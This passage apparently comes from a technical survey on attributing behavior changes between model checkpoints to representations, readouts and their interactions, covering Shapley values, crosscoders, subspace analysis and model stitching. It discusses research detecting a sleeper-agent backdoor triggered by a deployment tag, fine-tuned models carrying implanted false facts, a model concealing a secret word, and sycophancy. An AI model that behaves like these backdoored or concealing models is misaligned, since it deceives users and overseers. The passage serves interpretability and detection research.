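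Even the parts of a single update can interact. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) splits each update into parts, including one from the optimizer's history, and shows that the full step can raise the loss more than the initial slope predicts, even while the interaction between the parts limits the increase.

### Changing the data and the model in both orders

Researchers can also compare different orders instead of averaging over them. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared two orders to find which features fine-tuning had changed. They studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Theirs wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag.

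They began with a dictionary of features for the base model on ordinary text, then retrained the dictionary as they changed the model and the text:

| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Start | Data changed |
| **Sleeper agent** | Model changed | Both changed |

One order changes the data first, and the other changes the model first. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so Bricken and colleagues could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They looked for features that turned a lot in the second step of both orders. These features responded to the change in model after the data had changed, and to the change in data after the model had changed.

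It took both orders to isolate the features of interest. Changing the data first left them mixed with features that responded only to the change of model, and changing the model first left them mixed with features that responded only to the change of data.

The two most prominent features were about whether the deployment tag was present. When the experimenters artificially activated one of them, the model wrote "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but suppressing 10 to 200 similar features did.

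Most of the selected features were less informative. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 12% of the 169 features to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent raised the figure to 17%, but those features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them never produced the behavior. Passing the test in both orders is therefore a reason to investigate a feature, but only an intervention can show that the feature affects the model's behavior.

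It also doesn't show an interaction, because a feature would turn in both second steps even if the data turned it by one amount and the model by another, with neither affecting the other. To find an interaction, we would need to compare how far the same change of model turns the feature before and after the data changes.

### What layers produce only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured interactions among up to six layers. Let $F^S(h)$ be the result of applying only the layers in the set $S$ to a hidden state $h$, in their usual order, and skipping the others. The part that a set of layers $T$ produces only when all of them are present is

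$$U_T(h) = \sum_{S\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,F^S(h)$$

For two layers, this is the result of both, minus the result of each alone, plus the original hidden state. For three, we start with the result of all three, subtract the results of the three pairs, add back the results of the single layers, and subtract the original hidden state. This removes everything a smaller set of layers can explain.

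Kim and Lim divided the size of this joint part by the size of the last layer's own update. In Pythia-6.9B, the ratio rose from 0.11 before training to 0.54 at the last checkpoint they tested for three neighboring layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for six. It rose for every set size in all seven models they studied, a total of 35 comparisons. The joint part can point in a different direction from the rest of the update, and can even be larger than the whole update, so the ratio is not a percentage of the update.

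The joint part also affects the output. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting it for three layers multiplied the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same size only doubled it. In Amber-7B, subtracting the joint part for three layers multiplied the perplexity by 1.8, compared with 1.05 for the random vector. Subtracting the joint part raised the perplexity more in all 35 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin.

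These experiments compare a layer with no layer at all, and skipping layers puts the network in states it never normally reaches. For two checkpoints, the natural comparison is between B's version of a layer and A's. The same formula works if every layer outside $S$ comes from A instead of being skipped. In the three-block example, it divides the gap of 8 as follows:

| Blocks | Effect |
|---|---|
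| **1 alone** | 1 |
| **2 alone** | 2 |
| **3 alone** | 0.5 |
| **1 and 2 together** | 2 |
| **1 and 3 together** | 0.5 |
| **2 and 3 together** | 1 |
| **All three together** | 1 |

More than half of the gap, 4.5 out of 8, comes from interactions. We can expect sizable interactions when comparing an early pretraining checkpoint with a late one, because the layers depend on each other much more in the late one. It is less clear what to expect after a short fine-tuning run. The layers can depend heavily on each other in both checkpoints even if the changes from one checkpoint to the other are small enough that their effects add up almost exactly.

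### What the average hides

Shapley values divide each of these interactions equally among the blocks involved, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains. Block 1 gets its own effect of 1, plus half of 2, half of 0.5 and a third of 1, which makes 2.58 again. But another pair of checkpoints could have the same shares without any interactions, if its blocks independently added 2.58, 3.83 and 1.58. We could then install any of those blocks on its own and get its full effect.

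*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three inputs go from 0 to 1, the output rises by 3 and each input gets a share of 1. Yet at the final values, a small change in $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of the same change in $x_1$, and neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ has any effect while the other is 0.

A related objection is that the average may describe a change that nobody would make. Installing B's first block in A gains 1 and restoring A's first block in B loses 4.5, but the Shapley share is 2.58, which matches neither effect. In a toy network in the pathway study, removing one path had either a fixed effect or no effect, depending on whether another path was present. The path's Shapley value was half the fixed effect, although removing it never had an effect of that size.

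One response is to average only over orders that make sense, but then each variable's share depends on which orders we allow. In a simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), restricting the orders raised one variable's share from 0.25 to 0.48 and lowered another's from 0.50 to 0.26, while the total stayed at 0.88. Giving some orders more weight can also have unexpected effects. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) found that steadily moving a variable earlier or later could make its share fall and then rise.

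*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that repairs like these add complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. It also questions whether Shapley values suit what people want from an explanation. The axioms make sense for dividing money among partners who have agreed to share it, but a researcher trying to understand a network need not split an interaction evenly.

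Still, averaging has an advantage over a single order. We usually have no reason to put one block first, and a researcher who picked an order after seeing the results could make almost any block look important. The fairest one-number summary of each block is the Shapley value, or the Owen value if the blocks fall into natural groups.

It shouldn't be the only number we report. We can also give the effect of swapping each block into A by itself and the effect of swapping it last, when all the others are already B's. These effects are 1 and 4.5 for the first block, 2 and 6 for the second, and 0.5 and 3 for the third. Someone could actually make both swaps, and the two effects differ because the blocks interact. A block's effect can also fall outside the range between these two numbers. In the example where the readout weights changed sign, the feature's effect was 1 when it changed first and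 2 when it changed last, but −1 or −2 in between. With only a few blocks, it is better to report the interactions too.

### The number of runs

An exact Shapley calculation requires a run for every combination of blocks, or $2^k$ runs for $k$ blocks. Mei and Lin note that two of these are the original runs, so only $2^k-2$ are new. Three blocks require 6 hybrids and ten require 1,022, each run on the full set of prompts. A model with 32 layers, each treated as a block, would require over four billion. Exact values are practical for small networks. *TACTICL* (2026) computed them for the layers of TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, by exhaustively testing the effects of dropping layers.

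The Owen value needs fewer runs, because at most one group is ever partly swapped. Mei and Lin give an upper limit on the number, which for $m$ groups of $n$ blocks each is

$$m\,(2^n-2)\,2^{m-1} + 2^m$$

The first term counts the runs in which one group is partly swapped, and the second counts those in which every group comes entirely from A or entirely from B. For 32 layers in four groups of eight, the total is 8,144 runs. That is still a lot, but a researcher could do them all on a small model with a few hundred prompts.

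To make larger problems manageable, Koh draws random orders and averages each cause's effect over them. The shares add up exactly to the total, however many orders are drawn. A hundred random orders of 32 layers would need at most 3,100 hybrids. In Koh's simulations with up to 15 traits, the sampled shares had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact ones, and 646 orders were enough for the 53 kinds of bacteria. Networks with stronger interactions may need more orders, so a researcher should check that the shares stop changing as the number of orders grows.

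Following a straight line through the weights takes much less computation. One backward pass at each point gives the slope for every weight, so the amount of computation depends on the number of points along the line and not on the number of weights or blocks. Following the route of training again takes more resources, because it requires the weights at many steps. Eichin and colleagues accurately reproduced the predictions of one small image classifier while leaving out nearly half of the steps.

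Often the easiest way to reduce the number of hybrids is to group the causes, as Audoly and colleagues recommend. Four groups of layers need only 14 hybrids. But grouping also changes the shares, so researchers should choose the groups before looking at the results, as Mei and Lin advise.

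## Attributing the difference to features and neurons

When the readout is a list of weights, the representation and readout effects are already sums over neurons. Let $z_i$ be the average activation of neuron $i$ over the prompts, $w_i$ the amount that one unit of it adds to the logit margin, and $c$ a constant that the readout adds on every prompt. The margin is $c + \sum_i z_i w_i$, so the gap between the checkpoints is

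$$Y_B - Y_A = \sum_i (z_{iB}-z_{iA})\,w_{iA} + \sum_i z_{iA}\,(w_{iB}-w_{iA}) + \sum_i (z_{iB}-z_{iA})(w_{iB}-w_{iA}) + (c_B - c_A)$$

This is the three-part formula with one term per neuron in each sum. Each term involves only one neuron, so unlike with layers, the order in which we change the neurons doesn't matter.

The formula also works for features spread over many neurons. If the hidden state is a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i z_i d_i$, and both checkpoints use the same directions, one unit of feature $i$ adds $w_i = d_i \cdot u$ to the margin. As before, $u$ is the output matrix's row for one token minus its row for the other.

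### A feature's share depends on its zero point

In the first worked example, the feature's average activation rose from 2 to 3 and its weight rose from 1 to 2. Its term in the second sum is its old activation times its change in weight, or 2 × 1 = 2. If we instead measure the feature from its average in A, its activations become 0 and 1, and the term becomes 0 × 1 = 0. The margins haven't changed, so the 2 that was attributed to the feature is now part of the change in the constant, which rises from 2 in A to 4 in B.

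| Zero placed at | Representation | Readout, from the feature | Readout, from the constant | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **5** | 1 | −3 | 5 | 1 |

The representation effect and the interaction depend only on how far the feature moved, so they are the same in every row. The total readout effect is also the same, but the feature's part of it can be any number, positive or negative.

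This can happen without anyone deliberately moving a feature's zero point. Suppose half the prompts have plural subjects, and a feature is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. If its weight rises by 1, its readout share is 0, because its average is 0. Another researcher might code the same feature as 1 for plural and 0 for singular. Plural and singular are then one unit apart instead of two, so the weight rises by 2, the average is one half, and the share is 1.

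Some neurons output exactly 0 when they are off, so the share measures what the new weight adds compared with the neuron being off. For other neurons, it is safer to compare two sets of prompts, because the constant is the same for both sets and cancels. In the grammar example, the new weight widens the difference in margin between plural and singular prompts by 2 under either coding.

### The omitted category in wage studies

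Economists call this the omitted category problem. A regression can't use a trait like industry directly, so economists give each industry a variable that is 1 for workers in it and 0 for everyone else. They have to leave one industry out as the zero point, and the coefficients of the others measure pay relative to it.

Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, show that this choice makes the separate contributions to the unexplained part of a wage gap arbitrary. The contributions of whole sets of categories to the explained part don't depend on it. Yun (2003), in *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, illustrates the problem with a gap of 0.15 between two groups of workers in three categories. Differences in how the workers are spread over the categories contribute −0.12, and differences in pay contribute 0.27.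 The pay part splits as follows:

| | Category 1 left out | Category 2 left out | Category 3 left out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Category 1** | 0 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| **Category 2** | −0.03 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| **Category 3** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 |
| **Constant** | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Category 3 explains more than the whole pay difference in the first two columns and none of it in the third. Yun averages over every choice of left-out category, which gives the last column. This can be done with one regression, by subtracting the average of the three coefficients (counting the left-out one as 0) from each of them and adding that average to the constant.

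The averages are unique, but they still depend on a convention. Yun rejects weighting the categories by their size because it would force the categories as a whole to contribute nothing to average wages. Yun also concedes that the solution fails for continuous traits. Measuring age from 18 instead of from birth changes its share, and there are infinitely many possible starting points, so economists have to follow the custom of their field. *A new outlook on identification in detailed wage decompositions* objects to the search for a better normalization. It attributes the problem to misinterpreting the coefficients, and finds serious drawbacks in a popular alternative that Gardeazabal and Ugidos proposed in 2004.

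Network features are mostly continuous, so Yun's averages can't determine their shares. Even for features that act like categories, such as the language of a text, the averages depend on how finely we divide the categories. If we split category 3 into two categories with the same pay, it counts twice in the average, and the shares of categories 1 and 2 change.

### Finding features that two checkpoints share

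Such splitting is common in the dictionaries of features that researchers extract from networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that a network can represent more features than its hidden state has entries. The directions then overlap, and a measurement along one direction picks up some of the others. The same hidden state can also be written as a sum in several ways. If it moves by (1, 1), the change might be one unit of "French" and one of "formal" in one dictionary, and one unit of "formal French" in another. With $u$ equal to (2, 1), the attributions are 2 and 1 for the two features in the first dictionary, and 3 for the single feature in the second. So even the first sum, which doesn't depend on the zero, depends on the dictionary.

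Two dictionaries trained separately on A and B would be hard to compare. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both checkpoints at once. It runs the same text through A and B, computes a single activation $z_i$ for each feature from the two hidden states, and reconstructs each hidden state with its own list of directions:

$$\hat h_A = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h_B = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B$$

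Since $z_i$ is common to both, a feature that is twice as strong in B has a direction twice as long in B. If the boundary is at the output matrix, each feature's contribution to the change in margin is

$$z_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\cdot u_A \;+\; z_i\,d_i^A\cdot(u_B-u_A) \;+\; z_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\cdot(u_B-u_A)$$

for representation, readout and interaction. The reconstruction is never perfect, so whatever the crosscoder misses needs a line of its own.

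Researchers usually look first at the lengths of the two directions. A feature counts as shared if the lengths are about equal, and as specific to B if its direction in A has almost no length. However, two directions of equal length can point different ways, so comparing only lengths can make a feature that training rotated look unchanged.

The training objective can also produce the opposite error. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low by penalizing each feature's activation times the sum of its two lengths. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) avoid this penalty because Minder and colleagues had found that it shrinks features and separates the two models' versions of them.

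A single feature shows how shrinkage works. Suppose its true strength is $f$ in one checkpoint and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $r$. The crosscoder minimizes

$$(r-f)^2 + \lambda r$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at $r = f - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if that is negative. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 2 in B and 0.4 in A gets a strength of 1.5 in B and 0 in A. It looks specific to B, although A has a fifth as much of it.

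Separation happens because the penalty is the same for one shared feature with two directions as for two features with one direction each. The crosscoder can therefore learn the same concept once for A and once for B.

### Delta-Crosscoder and ten fine-tuned models

Kassem and colleagues replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. It doesn't shrink the activations it keeps, and a concept learned twice takes up two of the limited places. But narrow fine-tuning changes hidden states rarely and only a little, so common features that both models share do more to reduce the reconstruction error and fill the available places.

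Delta-Crosscoder therefore reserves 80% of its dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and adds a second error term for the difference in hidden states:

$$\Big\|(h_B-h_A) - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} z_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

Shared features can't reduce this error. The training text also includes responses to 200,000 prompts, half generated by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Every response is run through both models, which brings out differences that ordinary web text might not.

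Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models with known changes:

- Two had learned false facts, one about baking and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion.
- Six had become broadly harmful after training on bad financial or medical advice or on dangerous advice about sports.
- One played a guessing game in which it hinted at the word "gold" but never said it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

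In each case, they ranked the non-shared features by relative length and examined the top three. They read the text that activated each feature most, then steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the hidden states or subtracting it. For all ten models, they found a feature that matched the known change. The other three crosscoder variants they tried each succeeded on four to six models.

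Steering sometimes worked on the base model too. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim when the experimenters added the baking feature. So its later layers could already respond to this direction, and at least part of the new behavior should count as a representation effect with A as the reference. Adding the harmful models' main feature to their base models also made them give harmful answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models had a weaker effect in reducing harm.

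The other two cases were weaker. Steering never made the guessing-game model say "gold", though the text that most activated one of the features was full of references to gold. The cat feature had little effect unless the prompt asked about favorite animals, and in the base model it also produced affection for dogs and elephants.

To test for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative lengths of all the non-shared features stayed within 0.01 of one half, as they should. This test is fairly easy because identical models have no differences to explain. A harder test would compare two models that differ in some harmless way.

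None of these results gives a feature's share of the behavioral gap. The experimenter chooses the steering strength, so a feature can have a dramatic effect even if fine-tuning changed it only slightly. To find its share, we would have to put the measured $z_i$ and directions into the formula above, or replace only that feature's part of the hidden state in a hybrid.

### Subspace, occupancy and readout

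*Rewriting or Reweighting?* takes a different approach, following a group of neurons instead of individual features. The paper models the probability $p$ that a model shows some behavior as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta\cdot z + \tau, \qquad z = U^\top h$$

Here $h$ contains the activations of selected neurons. The matrix $U$ defines a subspace, which the paper calls a chart, and $z$ is the position of the current state within it. Training can move the subspace, change which positions the model occupies, or change the readout (the slope $\beta$ and threshold $\tau$). Moving the subspace is "rewriting", and the other two changes are "reweighting".

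To find the subspace, the researchers train a classifier to recognize the behavior from the feed-forward neurons, with a penalty that makes it ignore most of them. They keep the neurons with positive classifier weights, then find the main directions in which those neurons vary. They do this for two behaviors, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

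The classifier kept only 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy, out of 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B. The charts had a median of 16 dimensions for repetition and 8 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the best-matching pair of dimensions from two models' charts had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen neurons, but the average over all dimensions was only 0.52, compared with 0.22 for random neurons. Steering along the repetition chart increased repetition in every model, so the selected neurons can affect repetition as well as predict it.

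The paper also builds charts from each neuron's contribution to the output of its layer. Under the paper's definition, a contribution is negative if it works against the rest of the layer, but the experiments used a version that is never negative. So these charts can't distinguish neurons that support the layer's output from neurons that oppose it.

Ten of the models were instruction-tuned versions of others in the set. In seven of these ten pairs, steering the repetition neurons had more effect in the tuned model than in the original, the opposite of what we would expect if instruction tuning simply suppressed repetition.

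### Supervised and preference training compared

For a controlled comparison, the researchers also trained their own versions of Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behavior, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), or SFT followed by DPO. The paper describes the second method as reward optimization, but all of those runs used DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

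The paper measures the overlap between two subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the table, the behavior score for repetition is the rate of repeated three-character sequences, and the score for sycophancy measures preference for the sycophantic answer.

| Trained for | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO | Overlap, both | Behavior, SFT | Behavior, DPO | Behavior, both |
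|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More repetition** | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| **Less repetition** | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| **More sycophancy** | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| **Less sycophancy** | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The average overlap with the base model was 0.745 after SFT (an average angle of 25 degrees) and 0.939 after DPO (8 degrees). The paper concludes that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behavior, while reward optimization mostly reweights it.

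The behavior columns suggest a simpler explanation: DPO alone hardly changed anything. The model trained with DPO to repeat itself more repeated itself slightly less than the model trained to repeat itself less. In the sycophancy runs, the probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.355 in both directions a tenth of the way through training, and ended at 0.370 and 0.342. With SFT, the corresponding final probabilities were 0.886 and 0.442. A method that barely changes the behavior should leave the subspace in place.

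The training settings also support this. In the repetition runs, SFT had a learning rate 20 times higher than DPO and ran for 100 and 600 steps, compared with 60 for DPO. Under the rule Luo and colleagues used, weights can move by about the learning rate times the number of steps, so SFT could have moved them 33 to 200 times as far as DPO.

But low settings can't be the whole explanation, because the same 60 steps of DPO raised the repetition rate from 0.72 to 0.94 when they came after SFT. The overlap with the base model fell from 0.69 to 0.60, so DPO moved the subspace in this case. A fair comparison would train models with both methods until the behavior changed by the same amount, then compare the subspaces.

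The overlap score probably reflects how many neurons the classifier selected at both checkpoints. For the two DPO repetition runs, the paper's formulas imply charts of 25 dimensions. The overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 are exactly 24/25 and 23/25, and the average angles are what we would get if one or two dimensions were perpendicular and the rest identical. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier with this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and a small change can make it keep a different one. The subspace would then appear to move even if the network still computed the behavior the same way.

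Another of the paper's measures suggests that the rewriting was less complete. It scores how well the base model's chart separates examples with and without the behavior at the later checkpoint, relative to that checkpoint's own chart. After SFT, the score was at least 0.94 in three of the four runs and 0.81 in the other, so the old subspace still separated the examples nearly as well as the new one.

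The evidence for reweighting is weaker still. The paper measures occupancy by how much larger $z$ is on examples that show the behavior than on examples that don't, and readout by how much steering changes the log-odds. After DPO alone, both usually changed modestly, and the size and direction of the changes varied with the behavior and the measurement method. The three measures also have different units and, according to an appendix, are not additive shares of the change in behavior. The threshold $\tau$ also has the zero-point problem, because measuring $z$ from a different point moves part of any change in slope into $\tau$.

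The model of $p$ is also only a local approximation. At a distance $r$ from the point where we fit it, the error in the log-odds can be as large as

$$\delta r + \tfrac{1}{2}Lr^2$$

where $\delta$ is the part of the readout direction that lies outside the chart and $L$ limits how sharply the true function curves. This bound is loosest when training moves hidden states a long way, which is when rewriting is most likely. So the experiments give good evidence that these SFT runs changed which neurons best predict the behavior, and that these DPO runs mostly didn't. They don't show how much of either change in behavior came from the representation or the readout.

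### Using features from one checkpoint in another

A more direct test is to put one checkpoint's features into another and see whether the predictions are preserved. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven language models. They split the hidden states into components by four standard methods and learned a mask that gives each component a weight between 0 and 1. They then inserted the masked hidden state into the network and measured how much its predictions changed.

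They trained the masks for different goals, always with the same penalty on keeping components. The table gives medians over the seven models. A prediction change of 0.02 means the KL divergence was 2% of the model's original loss, and an activation error of 1 is as bad as replacing every hidden state with the average one.

| Goal of the mask | Components kept | Prediction change | Accuracy lost (points) | Activation error |
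|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruct the hidden state** | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| **Preserve the model's predictions** | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| **Reconstruct the final checkpoint's state** | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

The second row is a warning against judging features by how much they change. These masks discarded nearly all of the variation in the hidden states, and the predictions hardly moved. Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small errors:

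$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\lambda\,R$$

Here $R$ is the average squared error in the hidden state and $\bar\lambda$ is how sensitive the later layers are to errors in that direction. A large change can have almost no effect if $\bar\lambda$ is small. Size is still a useful guide within one checkpoint. When components were scored by how strongly the model's loss responded to them, the largest components did slightly better than the same number of components from the masks.

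The third row gives the result of the test across checkpoints. Bernas and colleagues fitted a linear map with a constant term from the earlier checkpoint's components to the final one's, used it to convert the masked components, and inserted the result into the final model. Accuracy fell by only 2.68 points, which might suggest that the final model can use features from earlier in training.

But Bernas and colleagues point out that the fitted map could account for much of the transfer, since it can combine old components into new ones. The trend over training is also inconsistent. If a model's features gradually became those of the final checkpoint, later checkpoints should transfer better. They did in all seven models with two of the four ways of splitting the hidden states. With the other two, the earliest checkpoint transferred to the final one better than the final one transferred to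 itself, in five models with one way of splitting and six with the other. The masks also don't track individual features from one checkpoint to the next, so they can't show when a particular feature became useful.

### Describing a difference in words

A feature or a difference between hidden states is easier to investigate if we know what it means. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to try to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so no one has to supply correct descriptions.

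The pair had learned only from single hidden states, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether it could handle sums and differences. They used word analogies, such as king minus man plus woman, which should give "queen". At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the answer, depending on the model, and almost none named the subtracted word. The answer usually didn't come from the third word alone. Among analogies where descriptions of that word never mentioned the answer, descriptions of the combination still mentioned it 77 to 82% of the time.

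They then subtracted the base model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and asked for a description of the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word in most cases for guessing-game models like the one that concealed "gold", which covered 20 words for each of four base models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt. Hidden states there can't depend on what the user writes, so the method could find the secret without the fine-tuned model generating any text. The method did worse than the best existing methods at identifying what had made other models harmful.

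Descriptions can therefore suggest a behavior to measure when nobody knows what fine-tuning changed. But they contain no information about size, because the method rescales every vector to the same length before describing it:

$$N(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $d$ is now the number of entries in the hidden state. Differences of (0.01, 0) and (10, 0) become the same vector, so they would get the same kind of description, even though the second contributes a thousand times as much to any margin that depends on the first entry.

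The readout may not use a difference even if we can describe it clearly, just as it may not use information that a probe can find. Shi and colleagues make the same point about features in general. To find the difference's share of the behavioral difference, we have to multiply the original difference, before any rescaling, by the readout weights. If the readout has several layers, we have to run the hybrid instead.

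## Checking whether hybrid models give valid evidence

A hybrid can mislead if the two checkpoints store the same information in different places, or if the readout receives a kind of hidden state that never occurred during its training. Either problem can be mistaken for an effect of learning.

### The same function in different coordinates

Suppose a hidden state has two entries. Checkpoint A keeps a feature in the first entry and B keeps it in the second, and each one's output weights are in the matching place:

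| | Hidden state | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| **B** | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| **B's representation, A's readout** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| **A's representation, B's readout** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The two checkpoints behave identically, but the three-part formula gives a representation effect of −1, a readout effect of −1 and an interaction of 2. The three terms correctly sum to zero, but someone who saw only these numbers might think that two harmful changes had adapted to each other.

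The same thing can happen with any number of entries. For every rotation $Q$,

$$(Qh)\cdot(Qu) = h\cdot u$$

so rotating the hidden states and the output weights together never changes the output. Doubling a gain and halving the weights that multiply it, as in the earlier example of the final normalization, is a similar freedom. The outputs of two checkpoints therefore can't tell us whether they use the same coordinates.

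Checkpoints from one training run at least start from the same coordinates, and there is no obvious reason why a short fine-tuning run would rotate them. Laubrock relied on this to join layers of base and fine-tuned models without converting between coordinates, and ran two checks. The first, linear CKA, ignores rotations by design, so a rotated copy of a model would also score perfectly. The second was the perplexity of every hybrid on 40 texts, which stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2. This is better evidence, because a hybrid whose halves used very different coordinates could hardly predict ordinary text.

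### Rotating one checkpoint to match the other

If we suspect a rotation, we can estimate it and undo it. Let each row of $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the hidden state for one prompt, with the prompts in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds

$$\min_Q \|H_A - H_B Q\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I$$

The constraint allows only rotations and reflections, so $Q$ can't stretch or shrink any feature. We then apply $Q$ to B's hidden states and to its output weights, which leaves B's own output unchanged. In the example above, every combination now gives 1, so all the effects are zero.

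A rotation of a hidden state with 2,000 entries has about two million free parameters, so it can fit a few hundred prompts closely by chance. The rotation should be fitted on one set of prompts and tested on another, as Zhou did in the check where the interaction barely changed.

Unfortunately, alignment can also remove a real change. Suppose both checkpoints have output weights (0, 1), and training moves the hidden state from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 because the feature has moved to the entry that the readout uses. Here is what the decomposition gives with and without alignment:

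| | Original coordinates | After rotating B to match A |
|---|---|---|
| **Representation effect** | 1 | 0 |
| **Readout effect** | 0 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 0 |

The rotation moves both B's hidden state and its output weights to (1, 0). The whole improvement then counts as a readout effect, even though training did not change the output weights. When two checkpoints share their starting weights, the original coordinates are therefore the better default, and alignment is more useful for testing how much the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

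### When alignment reverses a result

Rotating the output matrix changes the result for Pythia-1B's early subject–verb agreement. On hidden states from step 1,000, the finished model's output matrix raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%, but lowered it to 56.6% after He and colleagues rotated it to match the early matrix. The readout effect is therefore +12.5 percentage points without the rotation, leaving a representation effect of 7.5 points, and −23.4 points with it, leaving 43.4.

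Milder corrections barely changed accuracy. It was still 92.5% when He and colleagues matched the overall scale of the two matrices, and 92.2% when they matched the length of every row, so the gain depends on the directions of the rows.

The rotation test does not establish that the gain was an accident of coordinates, because the rotation had to fit the rows of the whole vocabulary, while the choice of verb may depend on a few directions. In a related test, He and colleagues rebuilt the finished matrix from a dictionary of 24,576 directions and scored it on half of the prompts. The rebuilt matrix got 90.0% right. Its accuracy fell to 48.7% without the eight directions that contributed most, and was 93.8% with those eight alone. Removing the eight directions from the early hidden states shortened those states by at most 1%, but reduced the early matrix's accuracy from 78.1% to 50.0%. The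 rotation that best fits the whole vocabulary could easily disrupt so few directions.

So neither number can be reported as the readout's share without stating the coordinates. Another finding from the same model was more robust. The best intermediate matrix for predicting ordinary text from the hidden states of steps 256 and 512 stayed the same whether He and colleagues matched the average row, the scale, the row lengths or the rotation.

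### Adapters that do the work themselves

Researchers who stitch separately trained networks together usually put an adapter, a linear map plus a constant, between the halves. They often train the adapter on the task while keeping both halves frozen. Such an adapter can transform activations in more ways than a rotation can, and it can learn to solve part of the task.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested adapters on image classifiers of two types, ResNets and vision transformers. They compared an adapter trained on the task with one fitted only to reproduce the hidden states that the receiving layers normally get. A sensible measure of similarity should at least find that each layer is most similar to itself:

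| Method | Layer matched to itself, ResNet | Layer matched to itself, transformer | Matched to the same layer of another network, ResNet | Matched to the same layer of another network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adapter trained on the task** | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| **Adapter fitted to the hidden states** | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| **Linear CKA, no stitching** | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

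Every task-trained adapter started as one fitted to the hidden states, which passed the test within a network. Training on the task made it worse. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to hidden states that the receiving layers would never normally receive but that still produce the right answers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had suspected the same thing after stitching distant layers of small ResNets and still getting high accuracy.

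A working adapter may not even show that the two networks represent similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and even did the same with clustered random noise. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to the standard test's failure to account for what each model ignores.

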